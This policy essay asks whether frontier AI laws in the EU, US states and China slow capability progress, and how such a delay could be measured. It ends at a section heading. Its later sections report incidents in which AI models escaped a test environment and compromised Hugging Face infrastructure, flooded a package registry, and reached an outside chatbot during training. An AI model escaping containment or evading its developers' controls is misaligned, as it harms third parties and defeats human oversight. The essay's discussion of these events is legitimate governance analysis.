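# Whether AI Regulation Measurably Slows Frontier Capability Progress

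## What it would mean for a law to slow frontier AI

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws and government orders that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The European Union, several US states and the US federal government have all adopted such rules since 2023. Critics have consistently objected that the rules slow the technology down. Many supporters reply that they don't, while others would welcome a slowdown.

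A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Capability progress is the rate at which the best existing model improves, whether or not it has been released. This definition includes unreleased models because the public gets access to a model late in its life cycle, and a law can affect the model at several stages.

### The life of a frontier model

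Work on a model begins with pretraining, in which the developer, or lab, runs a huge amount of text through a neural network that predicts what comes next, and adjusts the network's numerical parameters, or weights, to reduce the errors. Labs measure the size of a pretraining run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. They measure its success by loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. The raw model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Kaplan writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest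 and harmless assistants.

Staff at AI developers start using models before training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. Its staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the 7 April date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

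Staff can use these models for legal or personnel work, but they can also use them to help design and train the next model, which bears directly on the pace of progress. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for later versions of Codex. It also cites Anthropic's figure of a fourfold mean gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. A lab may therefore get much of a model's value for further research before selling access to it.

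Testing takes place throughout this process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reports that a safety review separates each stage from the next, and that during internal deployment a model can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Outsiders test OpenAI's most capable models before public release, but not necessarily before staff use them. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said outsiders had finished only some of their tests before broad internal deployment, and another said the outside tests came after it.

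Release can also happen in parts. In 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners without those safeguards.

A lab develops its next model while customers use the current one, so a rule that interrupts sales need not interrupt development, or vice versa. The two activities compete for the same chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a hypothetical breakdown of a lab's computing power, with 64% going to research to raise capability and about 21% to serving customers. Labs also train on some of their customers' conversations with the released model.

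### Three kinds of delay

A law causes a development delay if a lab first builds some capability later than it would have without the law. It causes a release delay if a finished model reaches the public later than it otherwise would have. It causes a regional delay if a model on sale elsewhere arrives late, or never, in one jurisdiction.

Suppose a lab finishes a model in March and plans to sell it worldwide on 1 June. One country requires a regulator to approve the model's voice features before it can be sold there, and approval takes until 1 September. The lab sells the model everywhere else on 1 June. Its researchers have been using the model since March, and they start training its successor in April, as planned. The law has caused a regional delay of three months, but no release delay or development delay. The frontier has advanced as fast as it would have without the law, although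 a customer in that country could fairly complain that regulation had kept the best model from her.

Delaying the release of one model can slow or speed up work on the next. A long enough delay deprives the lab of income it could use to buy chips, which might postpone the next model. Over a short period, however, the delay might bring the next model forward, because chips that are not serving customers are free for research.

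A law can delay one lab without delaying the frontier. If a competitor outside the law's reach builds an equally capable model on the date the first lab would have, the law has changed which lab leads but not the pace of capability progress. A law that binds every leading lab leaves no such competitor.

All three definitions depend on what would have happened without the rule, and labs sometimes pause voluntarily. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an agent in training reached an external chatbot through a network misconfiguration. If a law had required the same halt on the same days, anyone counting idle days would have attributed the whole delay to regulation, even though the law had caused none of it.

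### How a rule could change the pace

The most direct way to slow development is to forbid training above some size, or to require a licence before it begins. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* of September 2026 proposes a milder requirement, not yet a law, that labs produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The delay would depend on whether a lab could write the documents while its chips were running or had to leave the chips idle.

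A rule could also restrict a lab's internal use of its own models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, treats automating AI research as a high-value use of these systems. If models speed up the development of their successors, labs lose research time each week that staff can't use a finished model, and they lose more when the model is better. Anthropic's fourfold figure doesn't imply fourfold progress, however, because a more productive researcher still has to wait for experiments to run.

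A law can also slow progress by diverting staff and compute. A report that lawyers can write costs money but takes few research hours, while evaluations that only the lab's own engineers can run take time from the people who would otherwise be improving the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing overhead during development. If every run needs a fifth more compute, a fixed stock of chips completes 1/1.2 as many runs, or roughly 17% fewer. OpenAI adopted this monitoring voluntarily, but a legal requirement with the same overhead would have the same effect.

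Restrictions on data could lower the quality of the models a lab trains, or force it to spend time finding substitutes. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that data protection law appears to be the main regulatory barrier behind late releases in Europe. But those delays affected the sale of models that already existed. A data rule would slow development only if it kept the restricted data out of the training run, wherever the lab conducts it.

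The remaining two channels are financial. A lab that loses a market loses revenue, and investors who expect strict rules may withhold funds before any rule applies. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, explain that if a firm cannot undo an investment and cannot foresee the conditions it will face, it may be rational to wait. A data centre is an investment of that sort. But to slow progress, the loss of money has to be large enough to change how much compute the lab buys. If a lab is limited by the supply of chips rather than by cash, it could lose a good deal of revenue and train just as fast.

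Other mechanisms would leave the pace unchanged or even raise it. In the simplest case, a law requires what the labs already do. A required test may also run alongside other work that would have held up the release anyway. Clear rules can save time. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of medical devices in which the first firm in a new category spent about a third longer in US approval than the firms that followed it, and the gap shrank once regulators issued objective guidance. Rules may also make customers more willing to trust a product, which could raise sales and fund more research. The evidence Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report for trust is thin, consisting of small gains from some privacy laws, and there are several steps between greater customer trust and an earlier frontier model.

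### Positions in the dispute

The Trump administration has made the most forceful case against regulation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and companies and think tanks make similar arguments. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen find that these critics rely mainly on studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, on comparisons between Europe and the United States, and on the burden of compliance for small firms. They grant that the GDPR probably did harm innovation in some respects, but warn that Europe also differs from the United States in other ways, including its smaller venture capital markets and patchwork of national legal systems. Evidence about start-ups or advertising firms also may not apply to frontier AI, because a handful of very rich labs build these models.

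A second camp thinks current rules barely affect development. CSIS found that the strictest US state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond them. If so, the laws can have changed little. This argument is weak because it assumes that industry practice arose independently of the laws. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and officials worked on both the company frameworks and the statutes. Labs may have adopted some precautions because they expected legislation, and comparing today's statutes with today's practice would not show that effect.

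Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen mainly blame uncertainty about what the rules are and how officials will enforce them. They consider the evidence for this stronger and more consistent than the evidence against regulation itself, and they suggest that the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, meant to free companies from burdens, may add to their uncertainty. Most of their evidence comes from other fields, such as nanomedicine and corporate investment in general. It is also hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of uncertainty in practice, since a new law usually brings a period of doubt.

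Finally, some people want the frontier to slow. They favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability improves without necessarily stopping it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that uncertainty about whether AI systems will behave as intended makes it necessary to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* records that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on pacing. This camp disagrees with the first about whether delay is harmful or beneficial, and measuring delay will not settle that disagreement. A person can consistently believe that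 present rules do not slow the frontier and that they should.

### Laws and orders, 2023–2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the US federal government shifted toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. Most of the dates below come from CSIS and GovAI, and others come from the website eTrade for all and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

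- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
- June 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom of California vetoes S.B. 1047, a frontier AI bill.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- July 2025: The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
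- September 2025: Governor Newsom signs S.B. 53, California's frontier AI law.
- November 2025: The European Commission proposes to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: S.B. 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: The White House publishes recommendations for a federal AI law.
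- June 2026: The White House sets up a voluntary framework for government access to models before release.
- 12 June 2026: The US government restricts foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- August 2026: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models become enforceable.

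## What the laws require, and at which stage of a model's life

A law can directly delay a frontier model only if it requires the lab to complete a task or wait for someone else before continuing work. The legal texts specify what triggers each duty, such as the start of training or the first sale, and whether a lab needs anyone's consent to take the next step. They don't show how many hours compliance takes, or which precautions a lab adopts early because it expects a law. But if a law requires nothing of a lab before its next training run, any slowing of that run must be indirect.

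### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is a product, such as a chatbot, that uses a model. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the split arose because the Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose, and legislators added the section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The heaviest model duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

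These duties depend on the model reaching the European market. Under the definitions that accompany the European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), "placing on the market" means first making a system or model available on the Union market. "Putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use, but it covers only systems, not models, and only use in the Union. On a plain reading, a lab does neither if it gives a new model only to its own staff in San Francisco.

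Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The reason, according to Recital 25 on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research. The recital extends the exclusion to product-oriented research, so a commercial lab benefits as much as a university.

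Article 2(6) exempts only models whose sole purpose is research, so it does not cover a model that helps AI researchers in the spring and goes on sale in the summer. Frontier labs therefore have to rely on Article 2(8), which exempts their development work only until the launch.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal use, and Pistillo treats this as an open question. The case for coverage is that, under Article 2, a company's own use can count as putting a system into service, the Act binds deployers based in the Union, and it can apply where someone uses a system's output there. The main objections rest on the two research exclusions. Both sides can cite Recital 97, which exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A lab would call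 research assistance internal, but a regulator could reply that a model which writes much of the code for the next commercial model is essential to a product.

Once a model falls under the Act, Article 53 requires its provider to keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, and to inform companies that build on the model. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 further requires the provider to mitigate risks, maintain cybersecurity, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Neither article requires the provider to submit the model for approval, so a launch can go ahead if the documents and tests are ready by then.

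One duty can arise during training. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Labs plan large runs well ahead, so the notice can be due before the run ends. The lab can continue the run because it doesn't need a licence from the Commission. LawAI also reports that some legal authors think the duties apply from the first day of work on any model a lab intends to sell in the EU, and that only enforcement waits until launch. If they are right, the research exclusions delay penalties more than they delay the duties themselves.

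The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models covers more of a model's development. Companies can voluntarily sign and follow it to demonstrate compliance, and LawAI notes that the Commission intends to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to it. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter assess risk over the model's whole lifecycle, with lighter evaluations at trigger points that the lab defines, for instance by training compute. Pistillo notes that the chapter lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories also commit to base decisions about proceeding with development on whether the risks are acceptable. This commitment is the closest European law comes to restricting training, but the lab writes the criteria and decides whether the risks meet them.

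Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers seriously threaten a lab's European revenue, but a recall in Europe would not stop the lab from running its data centres in Texas.

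In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals cite late technical standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected", both of which concern high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive settings such as medical devices or hiring. They also say that model providers may now process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which the Act previously allowed only for providers of high-risk systems. LawAI's analysis, which postdates the amendment, still treats the Article 55 duties as binding. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to providers that put such a system on the market or into service, but Recital 12 specifies that it should not stop providers from developing the underlying ability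 to generate images.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that use more than 10^26 operations in training, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. New York and Illinois chose the same threshold, ten times the European one, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* observes. In California a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute, whether or not it releases the model. Most of the substantial duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

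A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company deals with catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Two of the framework's ten required topics concern internal use. The company must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. Another required topic is the security of unreleased weights.

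California lets each company decide what these procedures contain but penalizes companies that don't follow them. If a lab promises in its framework to keep a new model from staff until the model passes certain tests, the Attorney General can sue the lab for breaking that promise, which makes a voluntary pause enforceable. The lab can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

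The other duties require disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model, which the statute defines as making the model available to third parties. The system cards that labs already publish can serve as the report. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI points out that because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a developer can limit what the office learns by assessing internal risk less thoroughly. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

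S.B. 53 does not require a lab to wait for a reply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading labs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. The text fits that description, and it is not written to control the rate of development. Earlier bills in both California and New York went further.

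New York's RAISE Act changed considerably after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed amendments, which brought many of its provisions into line with California's, according to KPMG. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, regard the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. One is the deadline for incident reports, which CSIS puts at 72 hours. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also dropped a requirement for independent audits after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

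The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits. It repeats much of the Californian text, including the passages on internal use, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents, and must publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor checks whether the company complied with its framework and the other duties in that part of the Act. No model has to pass an audit before the lab trains or sells it. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the Act, and 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit duties.

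Under Section 18 of the Illinois law, from January 2027 no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" even partly in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file and the fee paid. The statement must list the company's names, office addresses, major owners and three contact people. The state agency may demand further information, but the section doesn't let it reject a company because its model is dangerous, as a training licence might. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A lab could also train a model entirely outside Illinois without filing. Section 18 still shows that a legislature can attach a condition to development itself, and a later amendment could make that condition harder to meet.

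### S.B. 1047, the law California rejected

S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have imposed requirements on developers before they began training a covered model, meaning one that used more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the final bill, a developer would first have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the technical ability to shut the model down completely. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later summarised the bill as a framework intended to prevent catastrophic harms, which would have required developers to create and implement comprehensive safety protocols.

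Before using the model for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill prohibited both release and any internal use outside those exceptions. Using a finished model to help design its successor would seem to fall outside them, so S.B. 1047 could have prevented a lab's researchers from using the model for that work. None of the laws in force in California, New York or Illinois contains an equivalent prohibition.

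CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of the most controversial provisions of S.B. 1047, and finds it in none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The bill also put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Penalties for violations that caused harm could reach 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or 30% for repeat violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million.

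Even so, the bill would have let a developer begin training without a licence or other state approval once its protocol and shutdown mechanism were in place. A lab could presumably have reused much of that mechanism for its next model. The delay would probably have been greatest for a lab's first covered model, or for one whose risks it could not honestly call reasonable.

### China's Interim Measures

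China regulates generative AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. This exclusion covers internal research more clearly than the exclusions in the EU Act do.

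Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this category includes general chatbots. Although the law calls the process a "filing", in practice companies complete it before launch, regulators test the service, and the Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of those that have finished. Companies therefore have to wait for officials, and a slow review delays the release.

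The Measures do apply to training in one respect. Article 7 requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where legally required. A company that plans a public launch has to consider these rules when it assembles its data. Penalties come mostly from China's existing cybersecurity and data laws, and regulators can also order a provider to suspend its service.

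### One model under six sets of rules

Suppose an American lab trains a model in January 2028, after all the American state duties have begun, and finishes on 31 January. From February to June, the lab's researchers use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. On 1 July, the lab releases the model worldwide. The lab has well over $500 million in revenue and has signed the EU Code of Practice, and training used more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that the lab offers a public chatbot in China, so that the Chinese rules apply, although the leading American labs do not offer one there.

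| Law | January: training | February–June: internal research | July: release | August onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; Code risk assessments | Code assessments continue; reach of the Act itself disputed | Articles 53 and 55 apply in full; report on the model to the EU's AI Office under the Code | Updated documents; serious incident reports |
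| California S.B. 53 | Framework, including security of weights; incident reports within 15 days | Framework procedures for extensive internal use; quarterly risk summaries | Transparency report by the day of release | Framework, summaries and incident reports continue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Broadly as in California; incident reports within 72 hours | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
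| Illinois | Disclosure statement on file; framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Framework procedures for extensive internal use; quarterly risk summaries | Transparency report by the day of release | As before, with an audit once a year |
| China's Interim Measures | None yet, but data rules matter for a planned launch | None | Security assessment and filing, completed before launch | Duties on content, security and complaints |
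| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and shutdown ability before training starts | Assessment before research use; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Same assessment and prohibition for release | Annual audit; incident reports within 72 hours |

The lab needs an official's cooperation at only one point in the table, before the July launch in China. A slow decision there would delay that launch but not the successor model. At every other point, the lab can proceed as soon as its own work is done. S.B. 1047, which never became law, is the only entry that would have prohibited the use of a finished model in February on grounds of risk.

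The duties in the February–June column could still delay the successor model. Suppose the lab's framework requires a one-week safety review before extensive internal use, and the model makes research 50% faster. Without the model, researchers complete one week of ordinary work during the review instead of one and a half. They make up the missing half week of work at the faster rate, which takes a third of a week, so the successor arrives a little over two days late. If the lab would have held the same review anyway, as several labs' published frameworks suggest, the law causes no delay.

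### How far the exemptions free a lab

Whether these laws can affect the pace of progress despite their research exemptions depends on the jurisdiction. China's Interim Measures, at least, have almost no bearing on it. In the EU, the answer depends on an unsettled reading of the Act and on a Code that signatories follow voluntarily. The American state laws, as written, can affect it. California and Illinois expressly regulate internal use, and their duties apply to a company that is still training its first frontier model.

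However, these clauses mostly require a lab to assess and report, and an incident in July 2026 showed how much they can leave out. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI, the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but it is doubtful that it had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to property, which lawyers tend to read as physical property, and an unreleased model may lie outside the Act altogether. The report had a firmer legal basis because the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale on 9 July. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of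 software packages. It may have read the law narrowly, but its silence is weak evidence of its legal reasoning.

California's law would often not cover such an event either. Three of its four categories of critical incident require physical harm or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether the OpenAI model used more than 10^26 operations, the statute's threshold for a frontier model. LawAI recommends extending the duty to all of a frontier developer's models, including those still in training, and giving the state power to investigate. California's Executive Order N-9-26 has already directed officials to propose a broader definition of a critical incident.

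Even a perfect reporting rule would not stop a lab from training a model, but it could lead a government to intervene afterwards. Labs might also move more carefully if they knew regulators would hear of every escape. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report dangerous conduct to the authorities, which makes it harder for a lab to ignore its own framework in private. These pressures are real, but a reader can't estimate from the statutes how many weeks of delay they cause.

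The rules are weakest for a model that a lab never releases. Such a model triggers no duty under China's Interim Measures and, on a narrow reading, none under the AI Act. California's framework and quarterly summary requirements still cover it, but the lab never has to publish a transparency report on it. Heavier duties at release would widen the gap between released and unreleased models, and could give a lab a reason to keep its best model in-house longer while its researchers use it to build the next one.

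## How an effect on capability progress could be measured

To estimate a development delay, a researcher needs a measure of capability and a believable account of when labs would have built their models without the law. Several good measures exist, although nearly all cover only models the public can use. The hypothetical dates are much harder to establish.

### Measures of the frontier

The broadest measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. Epoch addresses this with a method from educational testing. In the version it uses for a related mathematics index, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where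 θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can compare two models that have no test in common.

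The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Globaia explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. It also notes that older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It more recently estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

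METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It times people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 version of the data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses the same method on cybersecurity tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a doubling time of at most eight months.

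These tasks favour work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers public models. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A law could therefore slow kinds of work that METR can barely score without visibly affecting the time horizon, or the reverse.

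A simpler measure is the date on which any model first reaches a fixed level. In AISI's records, models first beat biology PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024, wrote feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, and completed expert-level cyber tasks in 2025. On the ECI, GPT-5 reached 150 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160 on 23 April 2026. These dates are easy to understand but less exact than they look. GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven weeks before GPT-5.5 Pro, may have been the first to reach 160, because Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 156.1 to 161.2.

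All these public series date a model by its release or by the day outsiders tested it. If a regulator delays the release of a finished model by three months, the ECI record falls behind just as it would if the lab had trained the model three months late. So a slowdown in the public series could come from delayed releases, delayed development or both.

Labs' unreleased models can be well ahead of their public ones. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Including internal models can also change the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that public models alone are consistent with one sudden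 jump in spring 2026 and an otherwise steady pace. With Anthropic's internal models included, the estimated rate of progress rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate, and an otherwise steady pace no longer fits the data. Labs could publish other internal measures, such as pretraining loss, but these leave out gains from reinforcement learning.

### Why there is no comparison group

Medical researchers learn what a drug does by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not. For a law and a capability, the quantity of interest is

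delay = T(law) − T(no law),

where T is the date on which any lab first builds that capability. The world supplies only one of the two dates. There is one global frontier, and no second frontier developed without the law.

Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, because a lab trains a model in one place and sells it in many. If European law slows training, it delays the model for Americans too, so comparing American and European customers would not show the slowdown.

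The starting date is also unclear. The EU adopted the AI Act more than a year before its duties for models applied, so a lab that hired compliance staff in early 2025 was responding to the law before those duties applied. If this early response slowed the lab down, the trend measured before that date is too low and the estimated effect is too small.

Chips, algorithms, investment and competition also affect progress, and they change all the time, which makes the effect of regulation hard to isolate. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen say the same of technology regulation in general, because rules rarely change in isolation and their effects may take years to appear. They also warn against using convenient proxies for innovation. R&D spending, for example, can include compliance costs, so a burdensome law might appear to increase research.

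### Interrupted time series

The most direct method extends the trend from before a law and checks whether later results fall below it. In its simplest form, the researcher fits

y(t) = a + bt + δ·post + error,

where y is the best ECI score at time t in years, a is the starting level, b is the yearly gain, and "post" is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The coefficient δ is the sudden change in level once the law applies. Dividing the size of a drop by the yearly gain turns it into time:

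months of delay = 12·δ/b.

Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year and the standard error on δ, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, is 2 points. A drop is then distinguishable from zero at the 95% level only if it exceeds 1.96 × 2, or 3.9 points, equivalent to 3.1 months of progress. With Epoch's current figure of 14 points a year, the minimum rises to 3.4 months. A standard error of 2 is realistic, since Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, 159.3 to 165.8, implies about that much uncertainty for a single model.

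A study this precise would still miss many real delays. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the conventional significance level, a true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 5.6 points, or 4.8 months of progress. If a law had delayed frontier progress by six weeks, most such studies would find no significant effect, and the law's defenders would be wrong to cite them as proof that it caused no delay.

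The same conversion works for the time horizon on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon doubles every four months, a three-month delay leaves it about 40% shorter than expected. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. METR could miss a 40% shortfall in a model like that until it had built longer tasks.

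All of this assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law, but that trend is hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early data for each of four capability measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several curves that bend upward did nearly as well on individual measures. A researcher who extends a straight line expects less progress than one who extends an upward-bending curve, and would therefore find a smaller delay in the same data.

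Epoch also noted that when labs release models more often, the record rises in smaller, earlier steps, which can look like faster progress. Any study of regulation would have to remove this distortion. If a law made each release more expensive, labs might release fewer models while training at the same speed, and the raw series would show a slowdown. Epoch corrected for this by drawing straight lines between successive records.

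The equation also allows only for a one-off drop. But a law that took up a tenth of every AI researcher's week would lower the yearly gain b, and the shortfall would grow over time. An analyst can add a term for a change in slope, but has to estimate it from the same few models.

### Comparing regulated and unregulated labs

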